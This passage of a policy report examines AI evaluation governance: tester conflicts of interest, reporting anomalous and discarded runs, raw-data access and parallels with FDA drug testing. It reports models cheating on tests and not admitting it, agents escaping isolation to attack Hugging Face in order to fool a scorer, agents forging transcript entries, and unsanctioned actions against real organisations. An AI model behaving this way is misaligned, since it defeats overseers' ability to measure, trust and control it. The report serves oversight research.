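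Government bodies often handle a conflict by recusal, where the official takes no part in decisions about the company concerned. This works for a junior tester, who can move to another model, but it works badly for the head of a body that has agreements with only five leading developers, because much of the job is comparing them. A director recused from every decision affecting Anthropic or a direct competitor could do little of that job.

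It is better to deal with such ties before the appointment, and the rule should treat ties to every developer alike. If an administration objected only to ties with companies it disliked, officials would learn to please the administration, which is another conflict of interest. The prospect of a later job can also create a conflict. Charnock and colleagues note that American rules on nuclear power and banking supervision require cooling-off periods, during which former inspectors can't join certain companies they oversaw. An AI testing body could do the same, though it would have to recruit people who could earn far more at a developer.

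### When most of the experts have a tie

Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the right expertise. Cooling-off periods make evaluators harder to recruit. Rotating evaluators keeps them from getting too close to any one developer, but each new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Charnock and colleagues therefore give particular weight to disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to the risk.

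How many evaluators a conflict-of-interest rule excludes depends heavily on which ties it bars. Suppose that 60 people in a country can test models for biological dangers, and that 40 of them have worked for one of five developers in the past four years, eight for each (again, invented figures). Each developer needs a team of six at the same time, or 30 people in all. A rule against ties to any developer leaves 20 people, enough for only three teams. If the rule bars only ties to the developer being tested, 52 people are eligible for each test, and all five teams can be filled.

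The narrower rule lets in people with ties to a competitor. According to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant when they write medical guidelines. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

AI testing can divide the work in a similar way, because drawing out a model's abilities and grading its answers are separate jobs. A tester with ties to the developer could try less hard to get past the model's refusals, and graders wouldn't notice because they see only the attacks that were tried. A tester with ties to a competitor has a reason to try harder, and officials can check any attack the tester reports by rerunning it. So a competitor's former employee may be a good choice to attack the model but a poor one to judge how much the results matter. The developer will probably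 object to showing an unreleased model to someone from a competitor, and a regulator would have to weigh that objection against the shortage of other testers.

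## Which anomalous results should be reported?

Skilled testers with no ties to the developer still get results that don't fit the rest. Someone then has to decide whether those results go into the report, and that person usually works for the developer. The phrase "anomalous result" covers at least four things:

- An extreme score is far above or below the other scores on the same test. For example, one participant in an uplift study might do four times as well as the average.
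- A rare dangerous output is a single harmful answer among many harmless ones. It may barely change the average.
- An unexpected behaviour is something the test wasn't designed to measure, such as a model leaving its test environment. It may have no score at all.
- A discarded run is one that the testers leave out of the results because they think something broke or the model cheated.

One event can fit several of these descriptions. When OpenAI's agents left their test and attacked Hugging Face, their behaviour was unexpected, and it also made those runs a poor measure of how well the agents could do the assigned tasks.

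An anomalous result can also make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model might score zero on a task it normally completes because a software tool failed. A developer has less reason to investigate that zero than an alarming score, so a reporting rule should cover anomalies that make a model look safer as well as those that make it look more dangerous.

### The same average with very different tails

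The Future of Life Institute told BIS that companies sometimes leave anomalies out of red-team reports because they look like one-off events that ordinary users are unlikely to repeat. It wanted BIS to see them anyway, since a single biological attack could be catastrophic. Developers usually report a mean or a median, and an official can learn little about the worst results from either.

In a footnote on this point, the institute gives the example of 100 biologists who drew out abilities that give 10% uplift on average. Ten of them might have found abilities that give 20% uplift, while another ten found nothing useful and the other 80 averaged 10%.

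That example is fairly mild, because the best testers did only twice as well as the average. The same average is also consistent with 95 testers who found nothing and five who found abilities that give 200% uplift, which would triple a person's performance:

(95 × 0% + 5 × 200%) ÷ 100 = 10%

| Results from 100 testers | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten at 20%, 80 at 10%, ten at zero | 10% | 10% | 20% |
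| Five at 200%, 95 at zero | 10% | 0% | 200% |

An official who knew only the mean would treat all three models alike. In the last case, an official would urgently want to know what the five testers did differently, because if they had found a method they could write down, anyone who read it might get the same 200%.

If a company can't share its raw data, the institute wants it to report at least the range and distribution of its results. The distribution is more useful, because a range of zero to 200% doesn't show whether one tester or fifty reached 200%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly calls for statistics such as the mean and maximum, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.

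### How many tries it takes to see a rare output

If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p on each try, the chance that one try misses it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent tries all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A test of 100 tries has a 63% chance of catching an answer that appears on average once in 100 tries, so more than a third of such tests would miss it.

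| True frequency | 100 tries | 300 tries | 1,000 tries | 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers when testers have seen none. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 100 tries without a dangerous answer, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. If the public sent the model 10,000 similar requests a month, a 3% rate would mean 300 dangerous answers a month.

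Suppose the testers saw one dangerous answer in 100 tries and the developer dismissed it as a fluke. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. A report of "0 out of 100" would hide that the answer can occur, and an attacker can keep asking. If the answer appears once in 100 tries on average, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

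These calculations assume that every try is independent and has the same chance of success, but real prompts differ. One dangerous answer from 100 different prompts could mean that every prompt works 1% of the time, or that one prompt works every time and the other 99 never do. The second case would be much more useful to an attacker, who could share the working prompt. Testers can often tell which it is by running the successful prompt another 20 times.

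The danger remains even if testers can't reproduce the answer. If a model gives an answer 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in 20 further tries. A specialist can still read the original answer and judge whether it would work, and that judgement should decide how seriously the developer takes it.

### The best of 100 testers will stand out by chance

Extreme scores need more caution. Suppose 100 testers are equally skilled and their scores differ only by luck, following a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average. If the average is 10% and the standard deviation is six percentage points, the top score would be about 25%. A headline could accurately say that the model gave one tester two and a half times the average uplift, even though the difference was due entirely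 to luck.

Chance could even produce the pattern in the institute's footnote. If chance spread the scores along a bell curve with a standard deviation of just under six points, the top ten testers would average about 20% and the bottom ten about zero. Chance couldn't plausibly produce the case where 95 testers score zero and five score 200%, because a bell curve has no such gap.

The top score also tends to rise with the number of testers. The best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A regulator comparing two companies' highest scores therefore needs to know how many people each company tested, or the more thorough company may appear to have the more dangerous model.

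To separate luck from skill, the developer could give the top ten testers new tasks of the same difficulty. Their average should fall back to about 10% if they did well by luck, but stay near 20% if they had found something useful. The report should include both rounds, since an official who saw just the second couldn't tell that the developer had retested only the top ten.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

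Discarding runs can change a result far more than one lucky tester can. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different figures from the same data in its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it would complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. One of the measure's creators warned in a January 2026 post that many people overstate its precision, and that it doesn't measure how long an AI can work on its own (METR, 2026).

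GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

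| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats to get the answer four times. If testers count the cheating runs as failures, the model's success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If they leave those runs out, it is 3 out of 6, or 50%. If they count them as successes, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so how testers count the cheating runs determines whether this task is above or below it.

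Each of the three methods can bias the estimate of a model's ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success can overstate its ability, because finding the answer is often easier than working it out. Leaving the run out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats more on the hard ones, the remaining runs will overstate its ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

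Suppose a regulator had planned to look more closely at any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. A developer that reported only 11.3 hours would have avoided the review, while reporting either of the other figures would have triggered it. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and long-term trends that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR reports that their review didn't change its conclusions.

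Regulators will meet this problem often because cheating is common. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that they did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of the five models, GPT-5.4. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include about 141 anomalies.

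In advice on the NIST website, CAISI suggests that testers may be able to find and discard runs in which a model cheated by hand if cheating is rare. If it is common, they could add a scoring check that marks those runs as failures. Marking them as failures makes sense when companies compete for the highest score, because cheating then doesn't help a model's result. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, a failure makes the model look safer. A model that breaks into the scoring system during a hacking test has shown that it can hack, even though it failed the assigned task.

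The definition of cheating can also change. In one hacking benchmark, CAISI originally told models not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability. It later allowed them to download and inspect the target software's source code, because human researchers would often do so. Testers could therefore have discarded a run under the old wording that they would accept under the new one. The number of discarded runs would not show this difference, so a regulator also needs the rule that the testers applied.

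A fall in cheating can also be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour and shared information about it, because this suggested that more serious problems would probably come to light too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### How American drug makers handle a failed test

Drug regulators have dealt with inconvenient results for decades. A manufacturer tests samples from each batch against a specification, such as containing 90% to 110% of the stated amount of the active ingredient. Regulators call a result outside those limits "out of specification". It might mean that the batch is bad or that the laboratory made a mistake, and the manufacturer would usually prefer to find a laboratory mistake.

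One way to get a pass is to keep testing. Suppose a bad batch fails 80% of the time. If the company may test it five times and report only a pass, it has a 67% chance of getting one:

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (1993), the FDA and a drug maker disputed how to handle failed test results. The government thought that any single result outside the limits meant the batch had failed. Judge Alfred Wolin disagreed, because a laboratory error might have caused the result. But he also held that a company must investigate before it retests, and that retesting alone doesn't count as an investigation. The company has to go through the original test step by step and record what it finds, even though this won't always identify the cause. Wolin set no fixed number of retests, although he suggested that five passes out of six results wouldn't be enough to overcome a failure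 and that seven out of eight might be.

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) explains how the system works now. The guidance itself isn't binding, but the regulations it cites are, and they require an investigation whenever a result is out of specification. The process has roughly these steps:

1. The analyst keeps the sample preparations, if they are stable, and tells a supervisor.
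2. The supervisor checks the method, calculations, instruments and raw data for a laboratory error.
3. If there is clear evidence of an error, the company invalidates the result, records the reason and keeps the original data. A retest then replaces it.
4. If there isn't, the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, leads a wider investigation that includes the manufacturing process.
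5. Any retesting follows a plan with a maximum number of retests that the company set in advance, often with a different analyst.
6. If nobody finds an error in the first test, the company reports every result, passes and failures alike, and the quality unit considers them all.

The FDA calls repeating a test to get a pass "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. It also warns against averaging the first result with the retests. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which is just within the limits. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average, but they vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable.

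The system still allows a company to overrule a bad result. In one of the FDA's examples, the first test gives 89.5% and seven retests all give about 99%. The investigation finds no laboratory error, but the manufacturing records and the other tests are normal. The quality unit might reasonably release the batch, but the 89.5% stays in the records and the company has to follow up on why it couldn't find the cause.

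A well-mixed drug sample should give nearly the same result each time it is tested, but an AI model can give different answers to the same prompt. The FDA allows statistical tests to exclude outliers from some highly variable biological measurements, but not when the purpose is to measure variation, such as checking that every tablet contains the same dose. Red-teaming for rare dangerous answers is much closer to checking the tablets, because the testers are looking for the odd answer. Unlike drug makers, AI developers have no official specification to test against. They could use their own danger thresholds instead, provided they write them down before the test.

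### What to log, and who may leave a run out

A rule for AI developers could borrow the main idea from drug testing that a company may exclude a result only for a documented cause. A developer could exclude a run because the server crashed halfway through, but not because the score was far higher than the others. A run that nobody could explain would stay in the results.

Before testing, the developer would record what it expected to find, which faults would justify excluding a run, and how many repeats it would allow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already asks developers to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It also asks them what would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. During testing, the developer would log every run it started, including those it abandoned. Software can do this automatically, so logging should take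 little effort.

Reading the log takes more work. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating, and it uses AI models to search the logs. It found that it helps to start with deliberately oversensitive AI reviewers, have people check what they flag, and then reduce the false positives. CAISI reports on the NIST site that it found several cases of successful cheating when it searched the logs of its own past tests this way. Testers may therefore have to reconsider a run long after they first counted it, which they can do only if they still have the log.

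The person who decides which runs to exclude shouldn't be responsible for getting the model released on time. In a large company this could be someone on a separate safety team, and in an outside evaluation it should be the evaluator. That person could check each run for faults without knowing how excluding it would change the headline score. If the team disagreed about an exclusion, the report could describe the disagreement, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends for disagreements over what results mean.

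The next steps depend on the kind of anomaly:

| Anomaly | First check | What goes in the report | Early notice to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme score | Repeat with new tasks | First and repeat scores; number of testers or runs | If the repeat confirms that the model has crossed a danger threshold |
| Rare dangerous output | A specialist reads it; testers rerun the prompt | A description, and how often it came back | If the specialist thinks it would give real help |
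| Unexpected behaviour | Reconstruct what the model did | What happened, and in how many runs | If it affected anyone outside the test or revealed a new dangerous ability |
| Discarded run | Look for a documented fault | Number of runs for each reason; the score with and without them | Only if it also meets one of the other conditions |

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example of how to report discarded runs. They let a reader quickly see how much the result depends on excluding those runs. If the score is 41% with the excluded runs and 40% without them, an official doesn't need to look into the exclusions further. A bigger gap would be a reason to ask for the records.

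These rules would add work even for careful developers, and someone could still invent a fault to justify excluding a run. But that employee would have to write down a false reason for a particular run, which is riskier than quietly dropping it from an average. Amending the European Code to require a list of exclusions would probably cost companies less than any of the other changes here.

### Notice within a week

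Most anomalies can wait for the next regular report. The Future of Life Institute proposed its one-week notice for those that may need immediate action.

The proposal covers only dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and military uses) that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's planned activities. Cheating wouldn't count unless it revealed such a capability. A dangerous capability that the company had predicted wouldn't count either, even if it was severe. A company could exploit this by predicting vaguely that its next model "may show improved biological and cyber capabilities", since few results would then count as unexpected. A rule based on how dangerous a result is, rather than how surprising, would be harder to avoid.

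A short deadline also produces false alarms. *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) points out that limits set two standard deviations from the average reject about 5% of results through random variation alone. Suppose a developer runs 400 tests in a quarter and four of them detect a real new danger. If 5% of the other 396 raise an alarm by chance, the regulator receives about 24 notices, and 20 of them are false. Fifteen companies, the most that BIS expected its rule to cover, would send about 360 notices a quarter, and officials would soon stop reading them carefully.

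Repeating each test that raised an alarm would reduce the 20 false alarms to about one, as long as the errors in the two tests were unrelated. Developers can often rerun an automated benchmark within a week, but an uplift study with human participants takes longer to repeat. A strict one-week rule would therefore force them to report the study's result before they knew whether it was real.

The settlement between Barr and the FDA addressed a similar problem with two time limits. According to *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*, an account of the 1994 court order in the trade publication Pink Sheet, the company had to report every out-of-specification result for the drugs it reintroduced, except clearly documented laboratory errors. Each report was due three working days after Barr found the cause or 30 days after the first result, whichever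 came first. The 30-day limit stopped Barr from delaying a report by never finishing its investigation.

Anomalous results should be reported faster when the product is already on sale. Under the FDA's rules, the maker of an approved drug must send an alert within three working days if a batch it has distributed fails a test, unless it finds the result invalid in that time. It follows up when the investigation ends. An AI model in public use is similar, since people could be exploiting a weakness while the developer investigates it.

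A recent case at the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a serious event can be reported in about a week. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test on 28 July 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute investigated and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its technical report was available by 5 August, eight days later, when Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted it. The report recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts had failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. But the case was unusually clear, because nobody needed to repeat the test to decide whether the agents had broken the rules.

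A reporting deadline of one week therefore seems reasonable for a dangerous output that a specialist has confirmed, for behaviour that affects people outside the test, and for any serious finding about a model already in use. For an extreme score on an unreleased model, the developer could have 30 days to repeat the test, but it should have to report the score before release even if the 30 days haven't passed. The regulator should also let a developer withdraw a notice without penalty if further tests don't support it. Otherwise the developer's staff will be tempted to report nothing until they are certain.

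## What does raw data let a regulator check that a summary does not?

An official reading a developer's description of an anomalous result has to decide whether to believe it. A report that nothing unusual happened needs checking just as much. How much the official can check depends on which records come with the report.

### From a conclusion to a rerun

A developer that has tested whether its model helps novices plan a biological attack could send the regulator anything from a one-line conclusion to everything needed to repeat the test. The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to require nine categories of information in every red-team report, so that officials could interpret each exercise and compare it with others. The table shows roughly where each category falls in that range. Each row assumes that the official also has everything in the rows above it.

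| What the developer sends | What an official can check | What the official still takes on trust | The institute's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conclusion | Whether it fits the developer's other statements | Almost everything | Errors or vulnerabilities identified; methodological limitations |
| Averages | Whether the conclusion follows from them | That no single result was far worse | Capability metrics |
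| The full distribution | How many results were extreme | What the extreme results had in common | None (this is the institute's fallback) |
| A score for each run | The arithmetic, the statistical tests and the effect of leaving runs out | That each run deserved its score | Outliers and other excluded data |
| Transcripts | Whether the grading was fair and how the model reached its answers | That the records are complete and another test would agree | Raw input data; raw output data |
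| The means to rerun the test | Whether the result holds up, and whether a different method changes it | That the model supplied is the one on sale | Testing methodology; scenarios and use cases; deployment environment |

If five of 100 testers found abilities that give 200% uplift, the distribution of scores would show that there were five. If the developer also listed each run's score, date and method, an official might notice that all five testers had used the same jailbreak.

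Even with all nine categories, an official might not be able to repeat the test. The institute's list doesn't include access to the model, and it includes the graders' marking guide only if "testing methodology" is read broadly.

The institute would allow the fallback when a developer can't share its raw data, but didn't specify who decides whether the developer can share it. If the developer decides, it could choose the fallback every time.

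Under the California and New York laws, a developer's summary could contain only conclusions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that both states leave developers a lot of discretion over what to report about the models they use internally. It proposes a common template, partly to make companies' reports comparable. The template's suggested evidence includes logs of misbehaviour the developer has observed.

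### What five random samples can show

The European Code gives officials at least five random samples from each relevant test, plus any runs that matter to understanding a risk. Samwald and colleagues intend the samples to help others interpret the results independently. If the AI Office later asks for more, developers must supply a "sufficiently large number".

Five samples are enough to find a common problem but not a rare one:

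| Share of runs with the problem | Chance that five random samples include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 50% | 97% |

The rule therefore works best as a check on grading. If graders gave the wrong mark to 30% of the answers, a specialist who read five at random would probably find a mistake. But five correct marks don't prove that the grading was good. Even if 45% of the marks were wrong, all five would be right about one time in 20.

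The samples from any one test will rarely include an outlier. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of runs, the official has a 95% chance of seeing none. If the same behaviour occurs in 1% of runs across 40 tests, the developer would send 200 samples, and the chance that at least one shows it rises to 87%. But a dangerous answer about a particular virus would probably appear only in the virology test, so the AI Office has to rely on the developer to recognise that the run matters and send it.

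The developer also draws the samples, and the AI Office can't see how. If a fifth of the answers are embarrassing, a developer that draws four random sets of five has about an 80% chance of getting at least one set with no embarrassing answers, which it could then send. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all the runs and choosing the samples itself.

With AI agents, even five samples can be a lot to read. One run may produce millions of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes, averaging about three-quarters of an English word). A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a run of two million tokens, and 500 hours to read five such runs.

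The Code expects test results to be reproducible, meaning that someone who uses the same data, code and conditions should get consistent results, but it doesn't require developers to give the AI Office the means to rerun a test. A developer can demonstrate reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation techniques, or by pointing to a successful peer review or a repeat of the test by an independent third party.

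### The same GPT-4 scores, read two ways

An early study of GPT-4, a model now long out of date, shows how a reader with detailed results can reach a different conclusion from the headline. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous requests.

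Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon. Outside specialists, who did not know which participants had used the model, graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether an answer included all the key steps) and completeness (whether it included the necessary detail).

| Group | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
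|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that none of the differences was statistically significant. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs many tests will therefore get some "significant" results by luck. OpenAI compared five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and difficulty) on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and GPT-4 made no difference at all, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%:

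1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A difference that chance would produce 2% of the time passes the ordinary threshold but fails the corrected one.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction for multiple comparisons. It presumably meant the biologists, who gained more. Both analyses use the same scores. The correction makes sense for someone searching 50 comparisons for any effect, but an official might have cared about total accuracy from the start. The fairest approach is for the developer to name its main measure before the study begins, so that it can't later choose the analysis with the more convenient result.

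To redo the test of total accuracy, an official needs each participant's five scores together, which the institute's fallback wouldn't provide. Averages, or even the full distribution of scores on each task, wouldn't be enough, because the result depends partly on whether the people who did well on one task also did well on the others.

The correction also reduces false alarms but misses more real effects, which OpenAI accepted is a poor trade-off when the danger is a biological weapon. The study was small as well. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as worrying. On the task about formulating the agent, four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it. A gap that size could easily be luck. With 100 biologists in each group, the same proportions would give 16 and 4, a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. Walsh (2024) likewise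 argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the score differences could have been significant with many more participants.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, thought the analysis of high scores wasn't reassuring. He argued that the participants worked alone for a few hours, while a real group could work together for a long time and learn from its mistakes. An official could use the raw data to correct the analysis, but not to answer that objection, because the study never tested a group.

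OpenAI released raw data with the study but withheld the tasks and marking guides because they could help an attacker. Outsiders could check the calculations, but not whether an answer that scored 8 deserved it. This matters for the completeness scores because people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had found more information or just written more of it down. A specialist who read the answers and the search histories might be able to tell.

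Walsh saw a similar gap in a study by the research organisation RAND, in which no team, with or without a chatbot, produced a plan that was likely to succeed. The plans may have failed for different reasons, which failing scores alone would not show. He suggested that comparing the plans' content could help identify ways to prevent attacks.

### Vioxx and three missing heart attacks

A company that applies to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA tabulated data on each patient in its main trials, not just averages. For any patient who died during a trial or left it because of a harmful event, the company must also send the full case report form. The FDA can ask for other patients' forms if it needs them. Its statisticians can then recalculate the results, try a different cut-off date, or check whether a few unusual patients account for an effect.

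The painkiller Vioxx shows what those records can add. In November 2000 the New England Journal of Medicine published a trial sponsored by the drug's maker, Merck. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took part, half taking Vioxx and half taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but the article's figures implied 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group.

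The data Merck had sent to the FDA included 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Three of them happened after the date on which the researchers stopped counting heart problems, which was a month earlier than the date for stomach problems. The researchers later defended the earlier date as one they had set in advance. With the three included, the Vioxx group had five times as many heart attacks as the naproxen group, up from just over four times.

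That change is fairly small, but the three cases mattered more because all three patients were outside a small group at high risk. The article had reported no significant difference in heart attacks among patients outside that group. In 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern, arguing that leaving out the three cases had made the article's conclusion misleading.

The patient records couldn't show why the groups differed. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. Having the records also didn't lead to quick action. The FDA published the fuller figures in early 2001, but Vioxx didn't carry a heart warning based on the trial until 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. An AI regulator could have the same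 problem if it received detailed records but had no rule for responding to a worrying result.

### Reading the Hugging Face logs

The records of an AI test can also show why a model did something. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without authorisation.

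The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. An official who had just the scores could have learned only whether each agent passed its task.

Judging from the logs, the agents joined the attack mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it, rather than to steal the answers. This was the reason they recorded most often, according to Greenblatt (2026). Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they already had a way to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for getting a flag in the wrong way. The logs can't confirm this motive, because a model's written reasoning isn't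 always a reliable account of why it acts.

The agents' goal affects what a developer should fix. If the agents had mainly been trying to get the answers, better protection for the answer key might have been enough. Agents trying to fool the scorer may attack anything that could reveal how it works, including another company's servers.

The transcripts are also a reason to distrust the benchmark's scores. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the intended weakness, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. Suppose 35% of the tasks are impossible. A model that scored 60% without cheating would have completed about 92% of the possible tasks, so its score would greatly understate its ability. A model that scored 80% must have passed some tasks by a forbidden route.

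The records weren't fully reliable. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments with tampering, but they couldn't rule out more successful ones. A regulator would be safer with a second record that the tested model can't reach, such as a network log.

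The investigators also could not assume that they had every relevant transcript. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen for signs of the break-in. It later searched for every agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. A regulator could run the same check wherever it has two separate records of a test.

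Three people did this work over six days at OpenAI's offices, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. They couldn't have read all the transcripts themselves. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, which is a guess, one person would need about 65 working years to read them. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough for an AI model to read a collection that size in under seven minutes.

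The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check.

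The AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A regulator could reduce this risk by having another company's model read some of the same transcripts, though the developer might object to sharing them. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators also couldn't question the main model involved. They could read what it had done but couldn't test whether it would do the same again.

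### Who would do all the work?

The obvious objection from companies is that handing over this much material adds work and expense. The US Chamber of Commerce had already warned about the cost of audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI had asked BIS for lighter reporting requirements than it proposed. To send raw records, each company would also have to collect, check and explain them.

In the Federal Register, BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in all, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. If one of them ran 10,000 tests a year and spent five minutes checking each transcript for trade secrets and personal information before sending it, the checking alone would take 833 hours. If BIS had required all raw data, as the institute requested, its estimate would probably have been far too low.

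Storage is a much weaker objection. The 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts, at two million tokens each, would take about ten gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Most of the work is in preparing and reading the records. The regulator would do most of the reading, so a duty to send everything could overwhelm its officials.

BIS could have proposed a less burdensome rule that required developers to submit a short report and keep the transcripts behind it for officials to inspect on request. As BIS noted in its proposal, the Defense Production Act already allows such inspections.

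Inspection on request works only if officials know what to ask for. The drug rules suggest a compromise in which an AI developer could send a score for every run, including discarded ones, and attach full transcripts only for runs that graders marked as dangerous or testers discarded. If the 10,000 tests produced 100 dangerous answers and 200 discarded runs, checking those 300 transcripts at five minutes each would take 25 hours. The developer would keep the other 9,700 transcripts, and officials could check a random sample of them for dangerous answers the graders had missed.

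The developer could still alter a transcript before an inspection. The regulator could detect this if the developer had sent it a digital fingerprint of each file soon after the test. A fingerprint is a short code that software automatically calculates from the file's contents, and changing even one word would produce a different code. Nobody can reconstruct a transcript from its code, so sending the codes would not reveal any dangerous answers.

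The rule would also have to specify how long developers keep the transcripts. A sensible minimum would be as long as the model is in use plus a few years, since people may discover a harm only after the developer has withdrawn the model.

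## How can sensitive results be handed over safely?

If a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, a regulator can use the transcript as evidence, but anyone who steals it could follow the instructions. In the Federal Register, BIS called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to weapons, and a measure that addresses one reason may not address another.

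| Reason for secrecy | Example | Who might misuse it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content could help an attacker | Steps for growing a virus; a jailbreak that still works | Terrorists, criminals, hostile states | Fewer copies, with better security |
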